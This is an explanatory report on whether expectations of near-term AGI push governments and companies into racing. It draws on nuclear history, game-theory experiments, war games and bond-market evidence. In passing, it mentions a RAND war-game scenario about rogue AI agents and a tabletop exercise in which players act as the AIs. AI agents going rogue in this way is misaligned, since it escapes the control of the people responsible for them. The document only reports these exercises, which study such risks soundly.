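Soviet leaders made a comparable mistake about biological weapons. The United States gave up its programme after 1969, and both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union still assumed that the Americans would cheat, and partly for that reason ran the largest bioweapons programme in history.

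### The warning about claimed arms races

Belfield and Ruhl conclude that policymakers should be sceptical when someone claims that their country is in a race. They worry about what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a military build-up that is poorly matched to the threats a state faces. They recommend better intelligence about a rival's capabilities and intentions. They think false alarms may be especially likely with AI, because software is harder to verify than missiles. The AI expert Missy Cummings, whom they cite, points out that AI advances are fairly easy to fake and that other countries may then spend heavily trying to match abilities that nobody has.

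Belfield's essay describes how this could happen with AGI. People who worry about AI safety might become convinced that a reckless rival had more than a 10% chance of getting AGI first, and support a crash programme to beat it. A programme that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak would have cost about $84 billion a year when Belfield was writing. Belfield advises such people to check that the race is real, to be careful when others emphasise secrecy, and not to give up their power as experts too easily.

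Ruhl originally criticised the essay, and the article the two then wrote together acknowledges that some crash programmes are justified. A broader objection predates both pieces. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites work from the 1970s in which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that the United States had not instigated the arms race with the Soviet Union, as well as Colin Gray's view that many particular national considerations drive arms competitions. An article in War on the Rocks describes Cold War studies prompted by concern that the "action-reaction" model, in which each side builds up in response to the other, had led to deeply flawed American policy.

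If these critics are right, correcting a belief about a rival will often slow a build-up less than Belfield and Ruhl hope. The growth of the American missile force after 1961 fits this view. But the critics' argument is about what drives arms races in general, and the 1958 forecasts were wrong even if that argument is correct.

### A Chinese bomb that really was close

Intelligence agencies have also underestimated how soon a rival would succeed. American experts had thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb, almost four years after the actual test. In the early 1960s, however, some officials in Washington correctly feared that China would soon become the fifth nuclear power.

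President Kennedy was deeply concerned about China's nuclear program and seriously considered using force to stop it. According to Fuhrmann, the options included hitting Chinese nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. The United States held back, partly because it thought the military costs would be too high, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Washington had correctly believed that a hostile state was about to get the bomb, but accepted that outcome rather than attack.

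### When governments attack nuclear programmes

Famous cases may be unrepresentative, so in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) tried to collect every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted a state as seriously considering an attack if, for example, a leader authorised a strike that never took place, or a government asked another for help with one.

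Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states are more likely to attack when they expect the other side to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. One sign of this threat is a history of violent conflict between the two states. In the version published in 2010, the estimated effect of violent conflict was 2.8 times its standard error, too large to attribute easily to chance. Another team later reproduced the figures using the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test the result on new cases.

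Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. Yet such consequences did matter in several of the cases Fuhrmann describes. India called off a strike on Pakistan in the 1980s partly for fear of condemnation, and George W. Bush declined to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because of the likely political backlash. Both findings could be true if threats lead governments to consider an attack and fear of the consequences then stops some of them from carrying it out.

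States have attacked nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1941, but mostly during wars already under way, such as the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. Israel's surprise raids on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 are the main exceptions. The 1981 raid killed 11 people and did not start a wider war, but it prompted a much more determined Iraqi effort to get nuclear weapons. That effort had brought Iraq close to success by the 1991 Gulf War.

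### Waiting, bargaining or striking

Fuhrmann and Kreps mainly explain which programmes are likely to be attacked, while Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, try to explain when. In their model, a state develops a bomb in two stages while a rival gets only occasional news of its progress. If the bomb would shift the balance of power enough to justify a war, the rival waits while it knows the programme is in the first stage and attacks when it learns the programme has reached the second.

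A rival that gets no news becomes steadily more suspicious. Suppose a programme has a 20% chance each year of completing the first stage, and then a 10% chance each year of completing the second. If no bomb has appeared and the rival has learned nothing, it should put the chance that the programme is in the second stage at 18% after one year and 59% after five. At some point it attacks on suspicion alone. Bas and Coe call the war "mistaken" if the programme is still in the first stage.

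When development becomes much faster, the rival generally attacks sooner. The programme is then less likely to succeed, even though the work is easier, and both war and mistaken war are more likely. Better monitoring makes mistaken wars rarer but usually makes war more likely overall, because the rival more often catches a programme in the second stage. This supports the earlier point that visibility cannot remove the motive for preventive war.

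To test the theory, Bas and Coe combined an updated version of Fuhrmann and Kreps's data with American intelligence estimates. They counted a programme as nearing success if the earliest date in the most likely range for its success was at most four years away. In peacetime, the chance of an attack was about 6% when success seemed near and 1.9% when it seemed further off, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*. Serious consideration of an attack was more than 14 times as likely when success seemed near.

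Perceived nearness had a much clearer effect on whether governments considered an attack than on whether they carried one out. Even when a rival seemed close to success, governments did not attack in about 94% of cases. The data contain 219 cases, so the remaining 6% can represent at most 13 attacks, and reclassifying a few could change the comparison.

The measure of nearness is also imperfect. Bas and Coe had only US intelligence estimates, although other countries carried out some of the attacks. Officials who already want to attack a country may also produce or favour more alarming estimates of its progress, so the estimates may partly reflect hostility.

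Israel's surprise raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 both fit the theory poorly. Bas and Coe assume that no potential attacker thought either country was close to success, since neither had finished a suitable reactor. But each country had one main facility whose loss would set back its whole programme. Israel may have attacked early because that target was still easy to destroy, rather than because a bomb was imminent.

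The belief that success is near can also lead to a deal. In a follow-up paper, Bas and Coe argue that states are most likely to agree to stop a nuclear programme either when it is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. A late deal is easier to enforce, because the rival can credibly threaten to attack at once if the state with the programme cheats, but the rival has to offer more. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse an early one and continue its programme. In 1994, the United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's programme, and the two countries then reached an agreement that ended the crisis for some years.

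### How well the nuclear analogy fits AGI

Belfield chose the German bomb and the missile gap as cautionary tales, so they show that mistaken races can happen but not how often. Belfield also mentions that the Soviet bomb programme was underestimated, and suggests that the naval race of the early 1900s may have rested on accurate intelligence. Fuhrmann and Kreps's data are more systematic, but they cover only targets without nuclear weapons. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, attacks between them should be rarer than the data suggest. Governments have occasionally considered striking a nuclear-armed rival, though, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969.

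The nuclear programmes were secret state projects, while much of the AI race is between companies. A company can test a rival's released models for itself, so an error as large as the missile gap would be hard to sustain about them. It would be easier to sustain about internal models, including those that automate AI research. Unlike wartime Germany, companies often gain from appearing further ahead to rivals and investors than they are, as Khrushchev did.

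Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the competing AI companies to rival Mafia families, and the American lead over China to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. China's leaders might act before America could use its lead against them, most obviously by taking control of Taiwan's chip industry. Ferguson calls the analogy imperfect, and the atomic monopoly ended more peacefully than this scenario would. The United States did not use it to attack the Soviet Union, which responded by building its own bomb.

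The nuclear cases also had clearer endpoints. A bomb test is unmistakable, and the Allies finally settled their doubts about Germany by occupying it. AGI has no comparable test, and a data centre training a far more powerful system may look much like one serving customers. A government that found no sign of AGI in a rival country could not be sure that there was nothing to find, the same difficulty Groves had in 1944.

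The timescales differ too. Bas and Coe used a four-year cut-off to separate nuclear programmes that seemed close to success from those that did not. By the forecasts of late 2026, every leading AI developer would count as close, so the cut-off would not help a government decide which rival to fear or when to stop waiting.

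## Laboratory experiments, war games and survey experiments

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can move the end of a contest closer while keeping everything else the same, which historians cannot do with a past race such as the one to build an atomic bomb before Germany. However, these experiments use students and small sums of money in place of governments and weapons. War games use more realistic players and crises, but give researchers much less control.

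### Cooperation when the end is near or certain

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó had 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, play the prisoner's dilemma for money. They played anonymously through computers and never met the same partner in more than one repeated game. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would continue, and the chance of another round was zero, a half or three-quarters. In the other sessions, everyone knew the game would last exactly one, two or four rounds. These are also the average lengths of the die-roll games, so Dal Bó could separate the effect of an uncertain end from the effect of a longer game.

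Cooperation rose with the chance of another round. Once the students had played a few games of each type, they cooperated in about 9% of choices when there would be no further round, 27% when the chance was a half and 38% when it was three-quarters. Results from earlier experiments were less consistent. In one from 1983, first-round cooperation was 18% when the chance of another round was about a tenth, 37% when it was a half and 29% when it was nine-tenths. But its participants played against the experimenter, and their pay was not proportional to the points they earned.

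A known last round reduced cooperation well before players reached it:

| Share of students cooperating | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game certain to end after round 4 | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Three-quarters chance of another round each time | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

The fairest comparison is in round one, when both groups could expect to play four rounds on average. Knowing the last round in advance already lowered cooperation by about 12 percentage points in that round. By round four, students who knew when the game would end behaved almost exactly like students who played only once.

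Theory predicted the direction of these effects better than their size. Backward reasoning implies that nobody should cooperate in a four-round game, yet more than a third of students cooperated at the start. When there was a three-quarters chance of another round, both players could have sustained cooperation throughout, but both cooperated only about a quarter of the time.

Small changes in payoffs mattered too. Dal Bó used two versions of the game that differed only in what players earned when both cooperated or both defected. When the chance of another round was one half, both players cooperated 19% of the time in the version where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, and 3% of the time in the version where it was not. This supports the general approach of the RAND model of two countries, in which the effect of nearness depends on the payoffs.

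The experiment tests only part of that model. When the die ended a game, the students stopped earning, whereas the arrival of AGI would bring a huge prize, a catastrophe or both. Students also could not bring the end closer by defecting, as a developer might by racing. Still, the results suggest that a date everyone treats as fixed could damage a truce more than an equally near but uncertain one. Most AGI forecasts are spread over many years, which makes them more like the die than the four-round game, but people who remember only the median may treat it as a deadline.

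### Why a shorter game needs more trust

People playing a game with a known deadline change their behaviour as they gain experience. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data from 340 participants in five earlier experiments whose results seemed to conflict on whether people learn to defect earlier. They then ran a new experiment in which more than 200 students each played 20 to 30 repeated games.

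Participants in every experiment gradually learned to cooperate as long as their partner did, up to a round they had chosen in advance, and to defect from then on. With more experience they chose an earlier round, as backward reasoning predicts. The earlier studies had seemed to conflict because beginners also defected early for other reasons and switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. As they stopped doing this, cooperation could rise even while they were choosing an earlier round to start defecting.

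Thresholds moved slowly, and when Embrey and colleagues simulated much longer experience, some cooperation survived wherever the payoffs had favoured it from the start. Companies and governments will approach AGI only once, without 20 practice games, so they may keep a truce for longer than theory predicts. But they also employ people who know the theory and can work out the backward reasoning without learning it by losing money.

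Embrey and colleagues found that people cooperate more in longer games because a longer game makes cooperation a better bet. Another common explanation is that people cannot reason backwards through many rounds. The earlier prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers illustrates Embrey and colleagues' explanation. Each developer gets 2 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and if only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose one developer thinks its rival will either race throughout or hold back until somebody races, and is choosing between the same two strategies itself.

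| Rounds left | Chance of a cooperative rival needed to make holding back worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 11% |
| 4 | Above 33% |
| 3 | Above 50% |
| 2 | No chance is high enough |

A developer that is betrayed loses one round's earnings however long the game is, but successful cooperation raises its earnings in every later round, so cooperating in a shorter game requires more trust. In the new experiment, Embrey and colleagues changed the length of the game and adjusted the payoffs to keep the required trust the same. First-round cooperation then hardly changed.

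If this carries over to AI developers, shorter timelines need not end a truce as long as something else makes cooperation safer. For example, inspectors who could quickly detect a speed-up would reduce what a company loses if its rival breaks the truce. But if payoffs and trust stayed the same, two companies that cooperated when they thought AGI was ten years away might race when they thought it was three.

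### Effort near the finish line

Economists have also run experiments on patent races, in which competitors invest in research and only the first to finish gets the prize. These resemble an AGI race more closely in one respect, because the players move towards a goal instead of waiting for the game to end.

*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested an influential model by the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers. In the model, two competitors repeatedly decide how much to invest, and investing more raises a competitor's chance of taking the next step towards the finish. The model predicts that competition is fiercest when the two are level. As one pulls ahead, the other should invest less, until the leader has a near-monopoly.

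Tied competitors did invest more when nearer the finish. But investment generally rose as players progressed, for reasons Zizzo could not explain, so the extra investment near the end may have had little to do with having a close rival. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Zizzo concluded that the experiment gave the theory only limited support.

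A newer experiment fits the theory better. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, randomly paired anonymous players who could see each other's position, and varied how far the players started from the target and whether one of them started ahead. Tied players put in the most effort, leaders put in less, and followers put in the least. Players who started behind were also less likely to win.

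The two experiments therefore disagree about how followers behave, which matters for monitoring in the AI race. Tan argued that a leader who can see that its rival is far behind may be able to slow down. This is more plausible if followers become discouraged, as they partly did in Kassab and Xie's experiment, than if they keep investing, as they did in Zizzo's.

Players in the newer experiment could also benefit from knowledge leaked from a rival's research, and those who had just done so invested significantly more in the next round. In Gan's model, sharing slows the race only because it prevents any lab from getting ahead. The players in the experiment could still get ahead, so partial leaks between AI companies might speed up the race even if complete openness would slow it.

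In both experiments, a player who invested more risked losing money but could not cause a disaster for both sides, so the results provide little evidence about whether a developer close to AGI would cut safety tests. The players were also students competing against strangers, whereas AI companies know each other well and can talk.

### What officials and experts recommended when AGI was a year away

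RAND has built a series of war games called "Day After AGI", in which players act as senior advisers to the American president. According to RAND's Girven, RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Together they played for more than 1,400 hours, which implies about 13 people per session.

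*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario that bears most directly on the question of nearness. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announced that it had reached what it considered AGI and asked for government support. A facilitator playing the national security adviser led the discussion, and the players recommended a response.

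Over six runs of the game, the players' recommendations depended on what they thought AGI would do. Those who saw a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American development or countering China's. Others emphasised safety and would give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

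Players therefore responded to the same news of an approaching AGI in opposite ways, much as the race models suggest they could. Those who believed the first mover would gain a large advantage tended to race, while those who believed a catastrophe would badly harm all sides looked for a deal. Predd and colleagues do not say in their summary how many players took each view, but they report that players often recommended investment and looser energy regulation to remove bottlenecks for AI companies, and discussed giving those companies sensitive or even classified data. Proposals to help American companies seem to have been common despite the disagreement about the larger strategy.

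Players also had to judge whether China's timetable and the company's claim were believable. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and work out whether an early lead would last.

The exercise does not show how much the 12-month deadline contributed to these recommendations, because every group received it. A group told about a ten-year Chinese programme might have reacted in the same way. The organisers also did not assign players their beliefs about first-mover advantage, and someone who already distrusted China may have been more inclined both to expect such an advantage and to recommend a tough response. The players advised only the American side, so nobody had to decide as China whether to accept an understanding.

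RAND's other scenarios cover different crises, so they give only indirect evidence about racing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions about rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants.

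*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises that are more informative about restraint, one each with senior German, Dutch and French officials. The officials needed international cooperation to manage the simulated crisis, but negotiations were too slow. Governments also had to rely on whatever information the AI developer chose to share. So even governments that want to cooperate may fail if they start negotiating only when a crisis arrives, as Brundage feared about short timelines.

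### Games with rivals at the table

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams represent the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Unlike the players in Two Moonshots, these teams can race each other, negotiate and break their promises. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew on the experience of people who had facilitated 43 games over four years.

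Racing tended to make the simulated world less stable, and the facilitators thought that cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players did make international agreements, so restraint was possible even when AI was advancing quickly, but the agreements were often fragile. Cybersecurity strongly influenced the course of the games, and unexpected crises could change it abruptly.

This evidence is more useful for identifying recurring patterns than for estimating how often they occur. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied on the facilitators' experience, and facilitators may remember dramatic games better than dull ones. Facilitators also influence the games they later report on, because they present the technology, introduce events and help decide what the players' actions achieve. Players who volunteer for a game about AI risk may also be more worried about it than the average official.

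The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, has run its own tabletop exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. The game begins after an American company has built a superhuman coder, an AI that can program better than the best human programmers. China has already stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, by Ω Labs, a local group that hosts the exercise, gives more detail. Players take roles such as the American government, China, a leading company's management, its safety team, the public and the AIs themselves. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months, so a session of three to four hours has room for at most eight turns, which would simulate between eight months and two years. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and decides what happens when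 players' actions conflict, rolling dice if the result is uncertain.

The game's scenario sets many of the important conditions before anyone makes a choice. AI is already automating programming, and progress speeds up from there. China has just stolen the technology, so the American players face a close rival they have reason to distrust, and China's player has to propose any deal as the leader of the country that stole it. If the players race, they may be doing so because AGI is near or because of the theft.

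Some sessions change the governments' characters instead. In one variant, a very capable American leadership is deeply worried about AI and leads an international pause. In another, China's government is the capable and worried one, and it also refuses to accept American dominance. A pause in the first variant would be largely a result of the instructions, so even a complete record of how many games ended in a deal would partly measure how the organisers set them up.

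The facilitator's beliefs also affect the outcome. A facilitator who expects AI to improve itself rapidly may let a small lead grow into a decisive one, after which cooperation looks pointless to the losing side. One who expects shortages of chips and electricity to slow progress would let the laggard catch up. Organisers could measure this influence by giving several facilitators the same opening scenario. They could measure the effect of AGI's perceived nearness by changing only the date at which the players expect it.

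These games are still useful for finding problems that simple models omit. The models by Abraham and colleagues and by Tan have no safety team that disagrees with its managers, no stolen weights and no government that depends on a company for information. In a war game, players have to deal with all of these under time pressure.

### Experiments that would change people's timelines

The most direct test would vary only how soon decision-makers expect AGI. Researchers could give some officials a briefing that puts AGI two years away, and give others the same briefing with the date changed to 15 years away. They would then ask each official whether to fund a crash programme, shorten safety tests, sabotage a rival or propose a joint slowdown. No published experiment appears to have done this with government officials, military officers or the leaders of AI companies.

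Such a study would have to look at more than the average response. In Two Moonshots, news of a nearby AGI led some players to recommend speed and others to recommend a deal. If a short timeline split survey respondents the same way, the two groups could cancel out, leaving the average unchanged. Researchers would need to ask beforehand how large a first-mover advantage each person expected and how much they feared a shared catastrophe.

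Experiments would also need to separate a person's own timeline from the one that person attributes to a rival. The attributed timeline alone set off the race between North and South. A survey could separate the two by keeping an official's own forecast the same and changing only a report of what Beijing or Washington expects.

Finding enough decision-makers is difficult. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs nearly 400 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 60% in support for speeding up. If RAND had divided the 119 participants in its pandemic exercises into two groups, it could have reliably detected only differences of about 25 percentage points or more. Even that is optimistic, because people in a war game discuss their choices and influence each other, so the number of sessions, which was ten, would matter more than the number of participants.

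Researchers can recruit members of the public in much larger numbers. Asking them about a pause or stricter regulation would help show what voters might accept, which limits what elected governments can do. Their answers would be weaker evidence of what a president's advisers would recommend, since advisers have secret intelligence and would be responsible for the consequences. Describing AI to respondents as a race with China would make both AGI seem closer and China seem more hostile. To separate these effects, some respondents would have to read about a hostile China with AGI still decades away.

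## Financial markets and investment in computing

Unlike players in a war game, investors and companies can lose a lot of money if they misjudge how near AGI is. The prices they accept and the amounts they spend are therefore another kind of evidence about their beliefs. Economists who study this evidence usually write about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

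### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

The real interest rate is the return on a loan after subtracting inflation. A standard formula relates it to impatience and expected growth:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is expected growth. Impatience, ρ, includes the chance of dying before spending one's savings, and σ measures how much people dislike being poor at one time and rich at another.

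People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If most people expect this, loans become scarce and interest rates rise. Fear of extinction has the same effect through ρ, the rate of time preference, because people save less if they think they may not live to spend the money. Long-term rates should therefore rise if people think transformative AI is near, whether they expect it to go well or badly.

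Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give an example in which σ is 1 and ρ is 1%. With growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 30%, the real interest rate would be 31%.

Nobody is certain, and doubt greatly weakens the effect. Suppose that growth stays at 2% for ten years and then either jumps to 30% or doesn't. With the same values of σ and ρ, a 30-year bond would pay these real rates:

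| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after ten years | Yearly real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11.0% |
| 100% | 21.1% |

The bond's payment is worth little to someone who has become enormously rich, so its price depends mostly on the scenario without a boom. Replacing the boom with extinction gives almost the same figures for probabilities up to 90%. A low long-term rate is therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of transformative AI, but weak evidence that they give it less than a 10% chance.

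### What long-term rates showed in 2023 and since

In 2023, Chow and colleagues argued from low real interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6% and had been below zero as recently as that March. In 2021, Britain sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of −2.4%. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

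Some researchers have preferred bonds to shares as a measure of how soon investors expect AGI. A chipmaker's high share price can reflect hopes for AI but not fear of extinction. Even good news about AI could lower share prices if it raised interest rates, because higher rates make future profits worth less today.

Real rates have risen since then. The ten-year rate went from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, in a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). In the example above, a rise from 1.6% to 2.75% would match an increase in the chance of explosive growth from zero to just under 30%.

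Halperin instead attributed the rise mainly to central banks' efforts to control inflation, and thought that investors still did not expect such growth in the next five or ten years, or perhaps even 20. He said this before the autumn's evidence of faster progress, but the rise since then has other possible causes too. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked high real rates to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Borrowing to build data centres can push rates up even if nobody expects AGI.

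Two falls in AI share prices in late 2026 did not settle why long-term government bond yields, the returns investors get at current prices, were high. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found that a fall in early November, amid worries about permits and regulation for data centres, had almost no effect on these yields, and concluded that government deficits, not AI, were keeping them high. But yields had dropped sharply during a fall in October as frightened investors bought safe government debt, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). Such a rush to safety lowers yields whatever people think about growth, so neither fall is a clean test.

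### How bond yields moved when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond yields changed around major model releases, rather than interpreting the level of interest rates. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Because many other things move bond yields, the paper compares these changes with those around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates.

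Bond yields fell around the releases of new AI models, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The standard formula predicts that yields would instead rise if a new model made people expect faster growth or extinction.

The falls were concentrated around releases that made AGI look nearer. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether the median AGI forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved earlier or later. Yields fell around the 17 releases where it moved earlier. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 0.7% of the time when yields are measured within 15 trading days of the date, and 4% of the time within 30. Yields did not change significantly around the 13 releases where the forecast moved later.

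A second test, which shifted the bond data in time instead of drawing random dates, supported the result over the shorter period but not the longer one. Leaving out any one release changed the result little, but leaving out certain pairs or trios made it statistically insignificant. The evidence that AI news affects bond prices is fairly good, but it comes from only a few events.

Investors' conclusions from the news are harder to determine. Under the standard theory, each release lowered either expected yearly growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in expected growth would total about 1.5 points, most of the 2% growth in the earlier example. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these effects seem surprisingly large and consider other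 explanations.

One objection is that AI could make the economy richer while making many savers poorer. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The gains go mainly to people who own risky assets. Other people expect to lose income, so they save more and accept lower returns on safe bonds. Chow and colleagues had already answered part of this objection in 2023, arguing that wealthy investors have the most influence on prices and would want to save less. The two sides disagree partly about whose expectations determine the price of a safe bond.

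Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest instead that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price.

The response of yields to a model release also seems to depend on the type of model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Investors may care about who will own the gains from AI as well as how soon AI will advance. Because yields can fall when AGI looks nearer, low rates are weaker evidence of long timelines than they seemed in 2023.

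Share prices are also hard to interpret. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written by AI apart from its preface, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking away their income. These investors might pay a high price for the shares even if they thought they were unlikely to lose their income.

### Saving to own a share of AI

The same fear could start a race among savers. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI replaces all human workers when it arrives, and their wages go to whoever controls the AI. A household's share of this AI labour depends on its wealth when AI arrives. In the main version of the model, a household 10% richer than another gets a 10% larger share.

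Each household therefore has a reason to save beyond the ordinary return on its savings. But when every household saves more, their shares stay the same and they all give up consumption for nothing. Maresca describes this as a form of prisoner's dilemma. The belief that AI may arrive is enough to make households save more, even if AI never arrives.

Maresca calculated first-year interest rates using two sets of forecasts, one based on older estimates by Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus:

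| Forecast | Competition for AI labour? | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra | Yes | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | No | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus | Yes | 16.3% | 12.5% |

Competition raises the one-year rate further under the Metaculus forecast because that forecast puts more of its probability in the next few years. This race is therefore more intense at the start when AGI seems nearer.

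Lenders here demand a high interest rate, even though more saving usually lowers rates. Only capital, such as machines and buildings, earns a share of AI labour, and lenders give up the chance to buy capital with the money they lend. Meanwhile, the ordinary return on capital falls because households have accumulated so much of it.

The model exaggerates what real households would do. Its households begin by saving around 80% of national output, which Maresca admits is extreme. They also all share the same beliefs, whereas most real people do not follow AI forecasts closely. Actual interest rates are far below those in the table, so there is no sign of such a race across the whole economy. The model may better describe investors who already expect AGI and can buy shares in the companies building it. Such fears also need not raise rates at all, since AI lowers the safe interest rate in Maresca's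 2026 model.

### Spending on chips and data centres

Corporate spending looks much more like a race than bond yields do. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Three of the four also raised their spending plans for 2026 during the year, as did Microsoft relative to an outside estimate:

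| Company | Plan for 2026 in January | Plan for 2026 in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |

These figures cover all capital investment, including Amazon's warehouses. Microsoft's October spending plan was $5 billion lower than its July plan, which Fitzgerald attributes to other companies delivering computing capacity late. Spending can therefore fall even if no one expects AGI to arrive later than they did before.

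Much of the money goes to Nvidia, which reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of this revenue, and net income was $65.3 billion. These results show very strong demand for AI chips, but they are not independent evidence of belief in AGI, because the large technology companies are among Nvidia's biggest customers.

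### The cost of building too late

Some executives argue that building too much is safer than building too late. In September 2025, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said on the technology podcast *Access* that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He argued that a company that had planned for superintelligence in five years would be badly placed if it became possible in three, and he expected it to be the most important technology ever.

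A company can accept this reasoning without thinking that AGI is likely to come soon. Suppose it would waste $200 billion if it built early and AGI came late, but would lose $1,800 billion if it didn't build early and AGI came soon. Building early is then the better bet if the chance of AGI coming soon is above 10%. If ordinary customers would use half of the extra capacity, the waste falls to $100 billion and the threshold falls to about 5%.

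The threshold also depends on rivals. If they all held back, being unprepared might cost the company only $200 billion, and building early would make sense only if the chance was above 50%. A company that expects its rivals to build therefore has a reason to build early even if it thinks AGI is far off. The argument applies better to a company with large profits from other businesses than to one that would go bankrupt if AGI came late.

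Much of the spending may make sense without AGI. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion, lasts five years and has to earn a 10% annual return. It needs to bring in about $26 billion a year after running costs. If ordinary AI services would bring in $30 billion a year after those costs, the company should build it however far away it thinks AGI is. At $20 billion a year, the data centre is worth only about $76 billion, and the company would recover the other $24 billion only if AGI or something else brought in new revenue.

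Current demand clearly explains part of the boom. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon showed strong demand for AI and enormous spending. The four large companies' planned spending for 2026 is about seven times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July, but they also earn money from advertising and renting out computing power, and their new data centres will operate for years. Fast growth in ordinary AI services could pay for much of the investment. Halperin likewise thought AI companies could keep growing very quickly, in a boom like that of the late 1990s, without bringing about transformative AI in the next five years.

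The timing of a company's purchases might reveal more about when it expects AGI than the total does. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, while buildings and power plants last for decades. A company that expects AGI in two years has a reason to pay extra for chips this year, while one that expects demand to grow steadily could wait for better chips. But a company that is already turning customers away would also pay extra for chips now.

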